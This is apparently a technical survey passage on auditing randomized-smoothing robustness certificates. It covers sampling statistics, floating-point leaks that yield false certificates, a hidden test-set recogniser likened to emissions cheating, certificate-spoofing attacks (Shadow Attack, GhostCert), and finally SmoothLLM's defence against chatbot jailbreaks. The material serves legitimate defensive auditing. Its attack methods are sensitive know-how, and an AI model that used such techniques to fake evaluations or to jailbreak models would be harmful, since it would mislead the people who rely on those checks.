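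These numbers are minimums, and a test that uses the minimum has little power. Suppose τ = 1% and an attack has lowered the probability of "Unsafe" to 0.5%. The chance of seeing no "Unsafe" votes in 459 copies is only 10%, and a single one raises the upper bound to about 1.4%, above the threshold. The test would therefore miss this violation nine times out of ten. To detect a probability of half the threshold with 95% power, the tester needs about 5,000 copies and can then conclude that the threshold was crossed if there are at most 33 "Unsafe" votes.

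The floor can make the test much easier. With σ = 0.5, a clean lower bound of 0.90 for "Unsafe" and a threshold of 1%, the certified radius is 1.80. Halfway to the edge, the floor is 0.30. If an attack at that distance brought the probability down to almost zero, 13 copies without an "Unsafe" vote would contradict the theorem. The tester needs hundreds of copies only near the edge of the radius, where the floor approaches the threshold.

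### Errors that the certificate allows

One confirmed violation could be bad luck, because the failure level α allows some clean lower bounds to be wrong. Cohen and colleagues certified 500 ImageNet images at α = 0.001, so up to 0.5 clean bounds would be wrong on average. The chance of at least one wrong bound can be as high as 39%, but the chance of four or more is below 0.2%, so four confirmed violations would be hard to explain by bad luck.

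A bound can be wrong without producing a wrong label inside the radius. In the running example, suppose the clean lower bound is 0.9000 but the true smoothed probability is 0.8997. The printed radius is then too large by about 0.001. The label would change within that extra 0.001 only if the network were almost as bad as the worst case in the proof, and attacks on real networks usually have to go well past the radius to change the label.

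The size of the error also helps distinguish bad luck from a fault. With 100,000 draws, a clean bound that is too high is typically too high by about 0.0003. If the code has no fault, a label change at distance 0.5 requires a true clean probability of 0.84 or lower, and random sampling will not turn 0.84 into a lower bound of 0.90 with that many draws. A tester can therefore limit the attack's perturbation length to 0.99 times the certified radius, which makes sampling error in the clean bound an implausible explanation for a violation.

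Cohen and colleagues derive a correction that turns the certified accuracy measured on a whole test set into a lower bound on the true certified accuracy. With 500 images, α = 0.001 and 99.9% confidence, the correction lowers an accuracy of 49% to about 48%. They considered the difference negligible and reported uncorrected figures. Zargarbashi and colleagues make a similar allowance for ProxC, whose calibration relies on ordinary certificates. Counting the certificates that may be wrong would raise ProxC's tolerance for false approvals from 5% to at most 5.1%.

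When an attack produces a confirmed violation, the tester should certify the unattacked image again with fresh noise draws, preferably more than the first time. In the running example, a million draws put the lower bound within about 0.001 of the true probability. If the new data show that the true probability is below 0.90, the first bound was wrong, and the violation may be one of the errors that α permits. If the new lower bound is again 0.90 or higher, the cause is probably in the noise, the arithmetic or the code.

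The tester should decide in advance how many times to rerun CERTIFY and should report every result. Rerunning it until it returns a convenient bound, whether high or low, is another form of selection. A slightly smaller radius on the second run is normal and does not show that the first was wrong.

### Testing many inputs

A test at 99% confidence has up to a 1% chance of a false alarm on each input. If a tester confirms one candidate for each of 500 images, the tests can produce up to five false alarms on average. The actual number will usually be lower because most attacked images are far from the limit, but the tester cannot assume this. Voráček stresses that a confidence level describes how often the procedure is right and does not guarantee that an individual interval is correct once it has been computed. This matters most when the tester publishes only the most alarming result.

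The simplest correction divides the allowed error by the number of tests. For 500 images and an overall false-alarm rate of 1%, each test is run at a false-alarm rate of 0.002%. Zargarbashi and colleagues use the same correction so that bounds for n calibration images hold simultaneously. They compute each bound at confidence 1 − δ/n, where δ is the total allowed failure probability.

Under this stricter rule, 5,200 wrong votes out of 10,000 are no longer enough, because chance alone would produce that many in about 0.003% of tests. The tester would need 5,206. In most cases, the correction takes little extra computation. For thresholds near zero, the minimum number of copies depends on ln(1/α), so dividing α by 500 multiplies that number by about 2.4.

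A tester can also reduce the number of tests by using the attack's own draws to rank the images, although those draws can't serve as proof. If the tester confirms only the ten most suspicious images on fresh noise, the allowed error only has to be divided by ten. Each test then gets 0.1%, and 5,200 out of 10,000 is sufficient again. Each perturbation the tester confirms counts as a separate test, even if several are of the same image.

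### What a null result supports

If none of the attack's candidates passes confirmation, the tester can report that this search found no violation and how large a violation the confirmation would have detected. For example, the tester might report attacking 500 certified images with SmoothAdv and retesting the best candidate for each on 10,000 fresh noisy copies, with an overall false-alarm rate of 1%. For a limit of 1/2, that test has at least 95% power to detect any candidate whose smoothed probability is 0.03 or more below the limit.

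This statement covers only the 500 candidates, so it does not give 95% or 99% confidence that the certificates are correct. Each candidate's votes come from random noise samples, so they support a confidence bound on its smoothed probability. But a certificate covers every perturbation within the radius, and the candidates are not a random sample of those perturbations.

Random perturbations would not fix this. If a tester drew 10,000 of them and none violated the certificate, the tester could use the zero-count formula to conclude with 99% confidence that fewer than 0.05% of such perturbations violate it. But an attacker needs only one that does, and those may be far too rare for random sampling to find.

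A tester can easily calculate the power of the confirmation but not the chance that the search would have found an existing violation, which has to be measured on planted errors. In the linear control from the previous section, the true distance to the boundary is 0.649. If the tester multiplies the printed radius of 0.641 by 1.1, the certified radius becomes 0.705, which exceeds the true distance and makes the certificate false. The complete procedure, from the attack to the corrected test on fresh noise, should report a violation. Repeating this with smaller planted errors shows how large an error must be for the procedure to detect it on the linear classifier, though the search may do worse on a deep network.

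## Checking the code and assumptions behind the proof

An attack can refute a certificate only if some perturbation within the certified radius violates it, and with an ordinary classifier, many coding errors produce no such perturbation. Suppose a programming error multiplies every printed radius by 1.2, so that the running example gets 0.77 instead of 0.64. The theorem does not support a radius of 0.77. But if the nearest image that the classifier labels differently is 1.00 away, no perturbation shorter than 0.77 changes the label, so no attack can find one. The perturbations that Cullen and colleagues found on CIFAR-10 were typically more than 50% longer than the radius, so a 20% error would have gone unnoticed on most of those images. Checking against the floor is a stricter test, but real networks usually stay well above it too.

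Other faults appear only at inputs that an ordinary search is unlikely to reach. Jin and colleagues looked for violations caused by rounding. In one of their examples, the printed radius is 333.6087764918925, but a perturbation of length 333.6087764918924 changes the prediction. They explain that PGD and similar attacks cannot find such cases. Even the interval between 10 and 10 + 2⁻³² contains about 130,000 floating-point numbers, and the gradient does not point to the ones that round the wrong way.

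A tester therefore has to examine the program and its assumptions directly. The best-studied example is the way computers add noise to an image.

### How rounding reveals the original image

Computers store most non-integer numbers in floating-point form, with a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent. When a program adds two such numbers, it rounds the result to fit this format, so it can never reach some numbers from a given starting value, whatever it adds.

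Voráček and Hein illustrate this with a toy 8-bit format. In this format, 6.5 + (−4.5) gives 2 and 6.5 + (−4.25) gives 2.25, and there is no representable number between −4.5 and −4.25. The format can represent 2.125, but nothing added to 6.5 produces it. Anyone who sees a noisy value of 2.125 therefore knows that the original value was not 6.5.

The proof of the certificate relies on noise making copies of two nearby images hard to tell apart. With rounding, the last digits of a noisy pixel still carry information about the original pixel. Voráček and Hein built a base classifier that uses this information. It takes a single number x, subtracts a constant a, adds a back, and returns 1 if the result is exactly x and 0 otherwise. In exact arithmetic it would always return 1. On a computer it almost always returns 1 if x came from adding noise to a, and often returns 0 otherwise.

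They set *a* to 210/255, or about 0.82, and drew 100,000 noisy copies with σ = 0.5. Every copy received the label 1. A simple lower bound gave a smoothed probability of at least 0.994 and a certified radius of 1.26, while the tighter Clopper–Pearson bound would have given a radius of 1.9. Zero is 0.82 away from *a*, inside both radii, but when they added the same noise to zero, 46% of the copies received the label 1, so the smoothed classifier returns 0 there. Even the looser bound implies that the probability of label 1 at that distance is at least about 0.81, so sampling error cannot explain the result.

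For whole images, Voráček and Hein used a classifier that applies the same test to every pixel value and returns 1 only if all of them pass. With σ = 1, this classifier gets a certified radius of 3.81 around a chosen CIFAR-10 image. They raised 512 randomly chosen values of the image by 1/255, an invisible change of length 0.09. The smoothed probability fell to 0.2 or less for every image in the test set, but the theorem requires about 0.9999.

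The proof fails here because, in floating-point arithmetic, the distributions of noisy copies of the two images barely overlap. Two CIFAR-10 images that differ by at most 2/255 in each value are at most 0.43 apart, so with σ = 1 and exact arithmetic, their distributions share at least 83% of their probability mass. Voráček and Hein found that in floating-point arithmetic, most pixel values have another value within 2/255 for which at most 99% of the noisy results could have come from both. Across half of the image's 3,072 values, the shared portion shrinks to 0.99¹⁵³⁶, or about 2 in 10 million. A certification run with 100,000 noisy copies would probably not contain any that could also have come from the other image.

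Voráček and Hein used this effect to produce false certificates for a whole test set. They divided the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups and selected 1,000 test images. Their classifier recognises noisy copies of these images by their last digits and returns the correct group. For any other input, it only checks whether the first pixel value is above 127/255. The standard procedure certified all 1,000 images at a radius of 3, with an allowed failure probability of 0.001. Yet a perturbation of length less than 1, which changes the first value by 240/255 and every other value by 1/255, changes the label of each image.

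A manufacturer could hide such a recogniser inside an ordinary network, so that the product gets large certificates on a known test set and works normally on all other inputs. Voráček and Hein compare this to the diesel cars that detected emissions tests.

A tester who has the model would not need a strong attack to expose the fault. Almost any small random change stops the recogniser from working, and the smoothed probability then drops to roughly 1/2 at a distance where the floor is above 0.99. Checking only the labels would be less likely to succeed, because the label changes only if the first pixel value changes a lot. The tester must also run the model in its original precision. Voráček and Hein warn that their examples will probably stop working if the calculation mixes single and double precision. In an ordinary network, which was not built to read the last digits, the same fault may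 have no measurable effect.

### The repair

Voráček and Hein remove the leak by rounding each noisy pixel value to a multiple of 1/255 before passing it to the network. The rounding then counts as part of the base classifier, and the Gaussian theorem still applies because it holds for any base classifier.

Rounding an ordinary noisy image to multiples of 1/255 does not remove every effect of earlier rounding errors. If a noisy value is almost exactly halfway between two multiples, an earlier error can change which one it is rounded to. In single precision, the estimated chance of this is about one in a million per value. That would affect about 0.3% of noisy CIFAR-10 images and 14% of noisy ImageNet images, which have many more pixels. The software that generates Gaussian noise also makes rounding errors.

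They therefore avoid adding noise to pixels in floating-point arithmetic. A rounded noisy pixel can take only a limited number of values, and the probability of each follows from the Gaussian distribution. The program calculates these probabilities once with high-precision software, then draws a random 64-bit integer and looks up the corresponding value. If the integer falls on the border between two values, the program counts that noisy copy against the label it is trying to certify. The only remaining assumption is that the program has a source of fair coin flips.

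With this repair, the one-pixel example gets a radius of 0.6, which no longer reaches the point at 0.82. On real CIFAR-10 networks, certified accuracy stayed within one percentage point of the standard procedure's at every reported radius. Certifying an image took 9.87 seconds instead of 9.82 if all images shared the same noise vectors, and 31.7 seconds if each image had its own.

Sharing noise between images does not invalidate any individual certificate, but it makes their errors dependent. Four wrong bounds among 500 images would be very unlikely at α = 0.001 if the noise were independent, but one unlucky set of shared draws could cause all four. A tester who finds several violations should therefore certify those images again with new noise before concluding that the code has a bug.

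### A disputed attack on smoothed classifiers

Jin and colleagues also report violations for randomized smoothing, but their evidence is much weaker. They trained a small network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones and smoothed it with noise levels from 1.0 to 7.0, while the pixel values ranged only from 0 to 1. For each image, they attacked the base classifier to find a perturbation, then generated 1,000 variants of the perturbation that differed from it only in the last digits. They counted the attack as successful if any variant within the certified radius changed the majority vote.

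| σ | Success rate with 100 noisy copies | Success rate with 10,000 noisy copies |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.24% | 0.05% |
| 3.0 | 8.81% | 0.38% |
| 5.0 | 17.00% | 2.56% |
| 7.0 | 21.11% | 4.79% |

Voráček and Hein could not reproduce this result and suggest two reasons. Jin and colleagues appear to have relied on a majority vote without a confidence bound, and their attack tries many candidates, so one may win the vote by luck.

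Sampling noise alone can make a valid certificate appear to fail. Suppose an attack tries 1,000 variants of an input, and the smoothed probability of the certified label is 0.60 at each one, which is consistent with the theorem near the edge of the radius. A vote over 100 noisy copies gives the wrong label about 1.7% of the time. If each variant gets new noise, about 17 of the 1,000 will appear to be violations, and the attack will almost certainly count as a success. With 10,000 copies per vote, the chance of even one wrong vote is negligible.

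The table fits this explanation. Rounding errors in the pixels do not depend on the number of noisy copies, and more copies usually increase the certified radius, which should make a real rounding fault easier to exploit. Instead, the success rate fell at every noise level. At σ = 7.0, successful attacks fell from 220 to 99, even though the number of certified images nearly doubled. Some of the remaining 99 could be real, but the published results do not show that any are.

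Jin and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how their success rate relates to the failure probability of smoothing. In the September 2024 version of their paper, they keep the 21.11% figure and do not mention the objection, and there appears to be no published reply elsewhere. They could settle the question by saving the successful variants and testing each one on fresh noise with a confidence bound.

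The objection does not apply to their attacks on deterministic certificates, which involve no vote. For linear classifiers with random weights, they found violations in about half the cases when they computed the perturbation's length in ordinary floating-point arithmetic. When they used a guaranteed upper bound on the length instead, the rate was about 5%. They also attacked β-CROWN, a program that proves properties of neural networks, and it wrongly verified 53 of 2,078 images.

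Subtracting a small safety margin from every radius would not fix these errors in general, because rounding errors can grow with the number of operations and the size of the inputs. Jin and colleagues say they can still find violations for some linear classifiers after subtracting 0.1. They recommend interval arithmetic, in which the program replaces each number with a range certain to contain the true value and reports the lower end of the final range. Interval arithmetic reduced the attack's success rate on random linear classifiers to zero. It would not by itself fix the leak that Voráček and Hein found, because that fault arises in the noisy images, before the program computes a radius.

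### Noise levels that vary with the input

Even with perfect arithmetic, a certificate can also be wrong if the system differs from the one in the proof. The standard proof assumes the same noise level σ at the original and the attacked image, but some designs choose σ separately for each image because a single level is too high for some images and too low for others. Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2021), in *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing*, showed that the certificates from earlier methods of this kind were not formally justified.

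The ordinary formula can fail badly when σ varies between inputs. Suppose the system uses σ = 0.50 for a CIFAR-10 image x and σ = 0.55 for another image 0.1 away. In 3,072 dimensions, nearly all noise vectors with the same σ have almost the same length, about 27.7 for σ = 0.50 and 30.5 for σ = 0.55, with a typical variation of less than 0.4. Suppose also that the base classifier returns A for any input within 29 of x and B for everything else. At x, it returns A on more than 99.9% of noisy copies, so the ordinary formula gives a radius of about 1.7. At the nearby image, it returns A on fewer than one copy in a thousand, so the smoothed prediction changes to B well within that radius.

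The difference in length grows with the number of pixels while the variation stays the same, so in high dimensions even a small change in σ separates the two clouds. Súkeník and colleagues call this a curse of dimensionality and prove that σ must change very slowly from one image to the next. They give a corrected theorem under such strict restrictions. One design they tested on CIFAR-10 and MNIST reduced some of the problems of a fixed σ.

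An attack on such a system has to recompute σ for every perturbed image. If it keeps using the original image's σ, it relies on the same false assumption as the certificate and will probably find nothing.

Choosing σ based on the certification results creates a similar problem. A program might certify each image at four noise levels and print the largest radius. Each of the four smoothed classifiers has a valid certificate, but the system that picks among them is a different classifier, and an attack may change which one it picks.

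### Faulty random numbers

The guarantee also depends on the random numbers. Dahiya and colleagues constructed two attacks in which someone who can influence the random number generator changes the noise distribution. The altered generator still passed the official test suite from NIST, the US standards agency, at default settings. That suite tests random bits, but a certificate depends on the Gaussian numbers that software computes from them.

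Suppose the code assumes σ = 0.5 but the generator produces noise with σ = 0.4. If the clean lower bound is 0.90, the program prints a radius of 0.64, while the theorem supports only 0.51. A tester can detect this by recording the noise and computing its standard deviation, which a million values determine to within about 0.1%. Subtler changes to the noise may pass any particular check, so Voráček and Hein recommend cryptographically secure generators, whose output no efficient test should be able to distinguish from true randomness.

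Accidental errors can do as much damage as tampering. Suppose a program divides 100,000 noisy copies among ten processors and gives each processor the same random seed. The run then contains only 10,000 different noise vectors, each repeated ten times. The program still computes the bound as if it had 100,000 independent votes, so it subtracts too little for sampling error. If the true smoothed probability is 0.90, the lower bound will be too high in about 16% of runs instead of 0.1%. The average vote and the standard deviation of the noise will look correct, so the tester has to search the recorded noise for duplicates.

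### Reused draws and radii rounded up

CERTIFY uses separate draws to choose the label and to compute the bound, but a programmer may use the same draws for both to save time. If two labels each have a smoothed probability of exactly 1/2, a correct run produces a false certificate at most 0.1% of the time. With reused draws, the program can certify whichever label happens to be ahead, so the rate doubles to about 0.2%.

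An attack would almost never reveal such a small difference, but a simulation can. The tester replaces the network with a coin flip, so the smoothed probability of each label is known to be 1/2 and every certificate is false. In 100,000 simulated runs, the correct procedure should issue at most about 100 certificates and the faulty one about 200. The simulation takes little computation because it doesn't run a network.

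Rounding can also introduce error at the last step. The joint certificate of Delattre and colleagues requires a binary search for the largest valid radius. If the search starts with the interval from 0.1 to 10 and stops after ten halvings, the remaining interval is about 0.01 wide, so reporting its midpoint could overstate the radius by up to 0.005.

Delattre and colleagues avoid this by returning the lower end of the final interval. Testing each radius also requires an inner search for the cut-off that separates the two labels in the worst case. A cut-off that is too high would make the worst case look too good and could let an invalid radius pass, so they use the lower end there too. Stopping early then makes the printed radius smaller but never too large. Their argument covers the error from stopping the search but not the rounding inside each calculation. A cautious programmer could add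 interval arithmetic to handle the rounding.

### What other fields have learned

Researchers in differential privacy face a similar problem. A differentially private algorithm limits how much any one person's record can change the probabilities of its outputs. In the simplest version, adding or removing a record multiplies the probability of any output by at most e^ε, so a smaller ε means more privacy. A proof gives an upper bound on ε. *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (2025) explains that bugs can make this bound wrong, and that auditors look for a lower bound that contradicts it.

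The auditor tries to guess from the algorithm's output whether a particular record was in the data. Suppose the claimed ε is 1 and the auditor wrongly answers "yes" in 1% of cases where the record was absent. If the claim is true, the auditor can correctly answer "yes" in at most 2.7% of cases where it was present. If the auditor were correct in 10% of those cases, ε would have to be at least 2.3. In smoothing, the probability floor likewise limits how far a probability can move between two neighbouring inputs.

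In *Debugging Differential Privacy*, Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022) audited the open-source code of Backpropagation Clipping, a training method that had outperformed the previous best by a factor of 30. Their measured lower bound on ε exceeded the claimed upper bound, with 99.9999999% confidence. Because they tested a real system rather than one built to fail, the result shows that this kind of test can find faults in ordinary research code. They also say that errors in privacy proofs and implementations are surprisingly common and can be very hard to detect.

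Privacy audits have two advantages that attacks on smoothed classifiers may lack. The auditor can often choose the record that is easiest to detect, and a large error in ε may change the output enough for guessing to succeed. A tester attacking a smoothed classifier has to find a bad direction among thousands of dimensions. But testing a new noisy copy takes only one pass through the network, while auditing a training algorithm may require training many models. Auditing from a single training run avoids this, but the 2025 paper examines evidence that the resulting lower bound can remain below the true ε, so a privacy audit that finds no contradiction is also inconclusive.

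*Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026) points out that audits based only on inputs and outputs work poorly on modern private algorithms, because these chain together many components. It proposes a grey-box audit that programmers can use like a debugger during development. A smoothing program also chains together a noise generator, a network, a vote count, a statistical bound and a radius formula, and a tester can check each one separately.

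Neural-network verifiers try to prove that no input in a given region changes a network's answer. If a verifier reports a proof and no attack finds a counterexample, the proof may still be wrong. *SoundnessBench* (2024) therefore tests verifiers on networks with known counterexamples. It trains the networks to give wrong answers at selected points and correct, robust answers almost everywhere else, so that attacks do not find the selected points. The benchmark contains 26 networks with 206 hidden counterexamples, and it exposed bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT, three well-known verifiers.

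The α,β-CROWN team later proposed a version of the benchmark for an annual competition between verifiers. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), every problem in that version has a counterexample, so a verifier that reports a proof probably has a bug. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) describes an updated version that adds a residual network, in which some connections skip layers.

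A tester cannot copy this method directly, because a single wrong point has no effect on a smoothed probability. The tester can instead use a simple base classifier for which a formula gives the smoothed probabilities or the true distance to the nearest label change. The program should then print a radius larger than the true distance no more often than α allows. The linear control is the most sensitive choice, because most other classifiers have a gap between the radius and the true distance that can hide the fault.

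### An order for the audit

It makes sense to run the attack last. Attack code often takes its noise function from the certification code, so a wrong σ or a faulty generator would affect both, and the attack would test the wrong classifier. The earlier checks also take less computation and identify the faulty component, while a successful attack shows only that something is wrong.

1. **Read the claim against the proof.** Confirm that the noise distribution, the value of σ, the distance measure, the pixel scale and the decision threshold are the same in the theorem, the code and the deployed system. Check that σ does not depend on the input, that the base classifier stores nothing between calls, and that any denoiser or rounding step is part of the certified model.
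2. **Check the sampling and the arithmetic.** Record the noise the program actually uses, measure its mean and standard deviation, and look for duplicates and correlations. Find out which precision each step uses and whether the noisy image is rounded before it reaches the network.
3. **Recompute the certificates independently.** Save the raw vote counts and have someone who has not seen the original code calculate the bounds and radii in higher precision. For σ = 0.5, a count of 90,300 out of 100,000 should give a radius of about 0.64, and a unanimous count should give about 1.9.
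4. **Run models with known answers.** These include the linear control, the coin flip, and the one-pixel classifier of Voráček and Hein, for which any radius above 0.82 is false.
5. **Plant faults and see whether the audit detects them.** Introduce one error at a time into a copy of the program and repeat the earlier steps.
6. **Attack the smoothed probability.** Use noise code written separately from the certifier's, and confirm any candidate on fresh noise.

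For a certificate that requires a numerical search, step 4 should include a special case with an exact formula. Delattre and colleagues show that their joint certificate reduces to the ordinary Gaussian one when the text does not change. With σ = 0.5, a clean lower bound of 0.90 and a threshold of 0.1, their program should therefore return a radius at or slightly below the exact value of about 1.28.

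The faults in this section suggest a first set of errors to plant.

| Planted fault | Effect | Check that should detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Noise has σ = 0.4, formula uses 0.5 | A radius of 0.51 becomes 0.64 | Standard deviation of the recorded noise; linear control |
| Ten processors share one seed | About 16% of clean bounds are too high instead of 0.1% | Search for duplicate noise vectors |
| Same draws choose and certify the label | Up to twice as many false certificates | 100,000 runs with a coin flip |
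| σ changes with the input | The ordinary proof no longer applies | Comparison of the code with the theorem |
| Noisy image keeps its last digits | A specially built model gets a false radius | One-pixel classifier |
| Search returns the midpoint | The radius can be slightly too large | Comparison with the exact formula |

One person should plant the faults and another should run the audit. *SoundnessBench* follows the same principle, since its counterexamples can be hidden from the verifiers' developers. The auditor should also receive some copies with no planted fault, because a check that flags every copy is useless.

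Running the attack alone on the same altered programs shows how much the other steps contribute. The attack should easily detect the wrong σ on the linear control, where the true distance to the boundary is 0.649. With the weaker noise, the base classifier returns A on about 95% of copies, so the program prints a radius of 0.81. The same attack may find nothing on an ordinary network with a large gap between the certified radius and the nearest label change.

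## Attacks that succeed without breaking the certificate

A program can pass this whole audit and still misclassify an attacked image, because the certificate covers only perturbations shorter than the certified radius and an attacker can use longer ones. On a large image, a perturbation longer than the radius can still be hard to see. An ImageNet picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so changing each by one step out of 255 gives a perturbation of length 1.5, more than twice the radius of 0.64 in the running example.

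If an attacker moves an image just past the boundary between two labels, the smoothed classifier either abstains or returns the wrong label with a tiny certified radius, and either result might make an operator suspicious. Two published attacks avoid this by moving the image so far into the wrong class that the wrong label receives a large certified radius.

### The Shadow Attack

Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, call such a result a spoofed certificate. Their Shadow Attack sets no limit on the length of the perturbation and instead penalises changes that people would notice. For a wrong label B, it looks for the perturbation δ that minimises

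L_B(δ) + λ_c C(δ) + λ_tv TV(δ) + λ_s Dissim(δ).

The three λs are weights, and the terms are as follows.

- L_B is the average of −log F_B over many noisy copies of x + δ, where F_B is the probability that the network gives to label B.
- C grows with the average size of the change in each colour channel, so it keeps the overall change small.
- TV, the total variation, grows with the differences between neighbouring pixels of δ, so it favours smooth changes.
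- Dissim measures how much the changes to red, green and blue differ, so it favours making pixels lighter or darker over changing their colour.

L_B averages logs, which makes it effective for spoofing a certificate, though not for lowering a smoothed probability. A large radius requires the classifier to label nearly all noisy copies B, and −log F_B is largest on the copies where it still gives B a low probability, so the attack keeps pushing those copies toward B.

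Ghiasi and colleagues attacked the smoothed classifiers of Cohen and colleagues, using 400 noise vectors and 300 steps. The attack found a mislabelled version of every image on which the classifier did not abstain. When they forced the changes to all three colour channels to be identical, it still succeeded on 98.5%. The table gives the average certified radii.

| Dataset and σ | Clean images | Attacked images |
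|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10, 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet, 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet, 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet, 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

The spoofed radii were larger on average than the clean ones on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, they were about equal at the lowest noise level and much smaller at the other two, although the paper's text describes the spoofed radii as larger on average. To save computation, Ghiasi and colleagues tried only ten of the 999 wrong labels for each ImageNet image, which may have weakened the attack there.

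On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, the average spoofed radius is almost the same as the radius in the running example, so the base classifier must return the wrong label on about 90% of noisy copies. The spoofed radii also vary less than the clean ones (standard deviation 0.14, compared with 0.23). A filter that rejected images with small radii would therefore probably reject more clean images than spoofed ones.

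Stronger training did not prevent spoofing. A CIFAR-10 classifier that Salman and colleagues had trained on SmoothAdv attacks gave clean images an average certified radius of 0.60 and attacked images 0.65. Certificates that don't use random noise were also vulnerable. CROWN-IBP trains networks so that a program can bound, layer by layer, how far a small change to the input can move the output. With certificates covering changes of up to 8/255 in every pixel value, nine small CROWN-IBP networks correctly labeled and certified 28% of clean images on average, but mislabeled and certified 33% of attacked ones.

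### GhostCert

The Shadow Attack's perturbations are long, and some are visible. In *Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defences with Ghost Certificates*, Vo, Haq and colleagues (2026) asked whether shorter ones would be enough. Their attack, GhostCert, changes only selected regions of the image. One program estimates which pixels matter most to the classifier's decision, and another divides the image along the outlines of objects. GhostCert picks the regions that overlap most with the important pixels, then perturbs them using projected gradient descent on noisy copies of the image, with a limit on the perturbation's Euclidean length.

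Vo and colleagues tested three defences on ImageNet: a single smoothed network, a smoothed ensemble of three networks, and DensePure, which places a diffusion denoiser before a large image classifier. For each defence and noise level, they used 100 images that the defence had labelled correctly and certified, with length limits from 2 to 10. The table gives success rates at σ = 0.25.

| Defence and goal | GhostCert | Shadow Attack |
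|---|---|---|
| Ensemble, any wrong label | About 100% | Up to 40% |
| Ensemble, a wrong label chosen in advance | Over 80% | Just over 20% |
| DensePure, any wrong label | 30% to 100%, depending on the limit | 30% to 65% |

In one example, the original image had a certified radius of 0.40. The Shadow Attack produced a wrong label with a certified radius of 1.14, using a perturbation of length 13.28. GhostCert produced one with a radius of 1.23, using a perturbation of length 4. Spread evenly over the image, these perturbations would change each pixel value by about 8.7 and 2.6 steps out of 255, respectively.

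The average spoofed radii are harder to interpret because they cover only images on which the attack succeeded. GhostCert's averages were close to or above the original images' average radius for the single network, but below it for the ensemble at σ = 1.0. Against DensePure, GhostCert's average radii were similar to the Shadow Attack's or slightly smaller, but GhostCert succeeded more often. Vo and colleagues still rate DensePure as the most effective of the three defences.

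Many attempts ended in abstentions. When GhostCert was used to force a chosen label on the single network at σ = 0.5, the system abstained on 84% of images with a length limit of 2 and on 45% with a limit of 10. An attacker who only wants to stop the system from answering could count these abstentions as successes too.

Vo and colleagues also asked online workers whether GhostCert's or the Shadow Attack's images looked more natural. Between 58% and 74% chose GhostCert, depending on the limit, so its changes are less obvious than the Shadow Attack's. Comparing the two attacks cannot establish whether people could tell a GhostCert image from an untouched one.

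### Why neither attack is a violation

The example above has two certificates. The first guarantees that every image within 0.40 of the original keeps the correct label. The second guarantees that every image within 1.23 of the attacked image gets the same wrong label. The two images are 4 apart, so both guarantees can be true. Ghiasi et al. and Vo et al. both state that their attacks do not invalidate the certificates.

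The two certificates would contradict each other only if the images were closer together than the sum of the two radii, here 1.63. An auditor who runs a spoofing attack can therefore also use its results to test soundness, with almost no extra work.

The distance for this check must come from the saved image. GhostCert scales the perturbation to the length limit and then erases the part outside the selected regions, so the final length can be well below the limit.

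### What a large radius does not show

Both attacks show that a large certified radius is not evidence of a genuine input or a correct label. The certification procedure receives the submitted image but no information about where it came from or what it really shows, so it can certify a wrong label as easily as a right one.

Cullen and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that a certificate cannot show whether someone has already altered the input. *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a classifier that ignores its input and returns the same label with probability 0.75 for every image. With σ = 0.5, every image would receive a certified radius of about 0.34, although most of the labels would be wrong.

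A certificate does support a narrower conclusion. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) explain in *Is Certifying ℓₚ Robustness Still Worthwhile?* that if an attacker changed the image by no more than the certified radius, the classifier gives the original image the same label. In the GhostCert example, this rules out an original with a different label within 1.23 of the submitted image, but the real original was 4 away. An operator can infer the original's label from the certificate only with independent reason to believe that the attacker's changes were within that radius. Even then, the classifier may have mislabelled the original.

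Certified accuracy partly measures correctness, because it is computed on a test set whose true labels are known. Mangal and colleagues prove that its expected value is a lower bound on accuracy under any attack within the radius, provided that the attacker's changes do not alter the true class. But an operator cannot use certified accuracy to determine which new images the system will label correctly.

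Cullen and colleagues argue in the 2025 paper that the absence of a certificate is the only reliable information an operator has. A missing certificate may be a good reason to look at an image more closely, but it is weak evidence of an attack because smoothed classifiers also abstain on many genuine images.

### Guarantees that depend on an assumption about the attack

The certificates discussed so far assume only a limit on the size of an attacker's change. The guarantees for some language-model defences also assume something about how attacks behave. SmoothLLM (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) protects a chatbot against jailbreaks, which are prompts that make a model comply with requests it should refuse. It makes N copies of a prompt, randomly changes a fixed share of the characters in each, and collects the model's responses. A judge labels each response harmful or harmless, and the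 system returns a response with the majority label, or a harmless one if there is a tie.

The guarantee applies to prompts made up of a harmful request and text added by the attacker. Robey and colleagues assume that the added text is k-unstable, meaning that the attack fails on a copy of the prompt exactly when at least k characters of this text have changed. They call this a simplifying assumption and support it with experiments in which changing 10% of the added characters could cut the attack's success rate to below 1%.

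With this assumption, the guarantee becomes a counting problem. Let α be the probability that a single copy produces a harmless response. Under the assumption, this is the probability that at least k of the random changes fall in the added text and really alter a character. The defence succeeds if at least half of the copies are harmless, which has probability

Σ C(N, t) αᵗ(1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed from t = N/2 (rounded up) to N,

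where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N.

Suppose a prompt has 240 characters, the attacker added 100 of them, and the defence replaces 24 at random. On average, ten of the replacements fall in the added text, and at least six do in 97.8% of copies. If k is 6, α is therefore about 0.978, and a vote over ten copies would almost never fail.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the assumption on two language models with 7 billion parameters each. As they changed more characters, the attacks' success rate fell quickly at first and then levelled off above zero. One of their fitted curves still gives a success rate of about 10% after ten changes. They therefore proposed the weaker assumption that an attack succeeds with probability at most ε once at least k characters of the added text have changed. The probability of a harmless response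 is then at least (1 − ε) times the probability that k or more changes fall in the added text.

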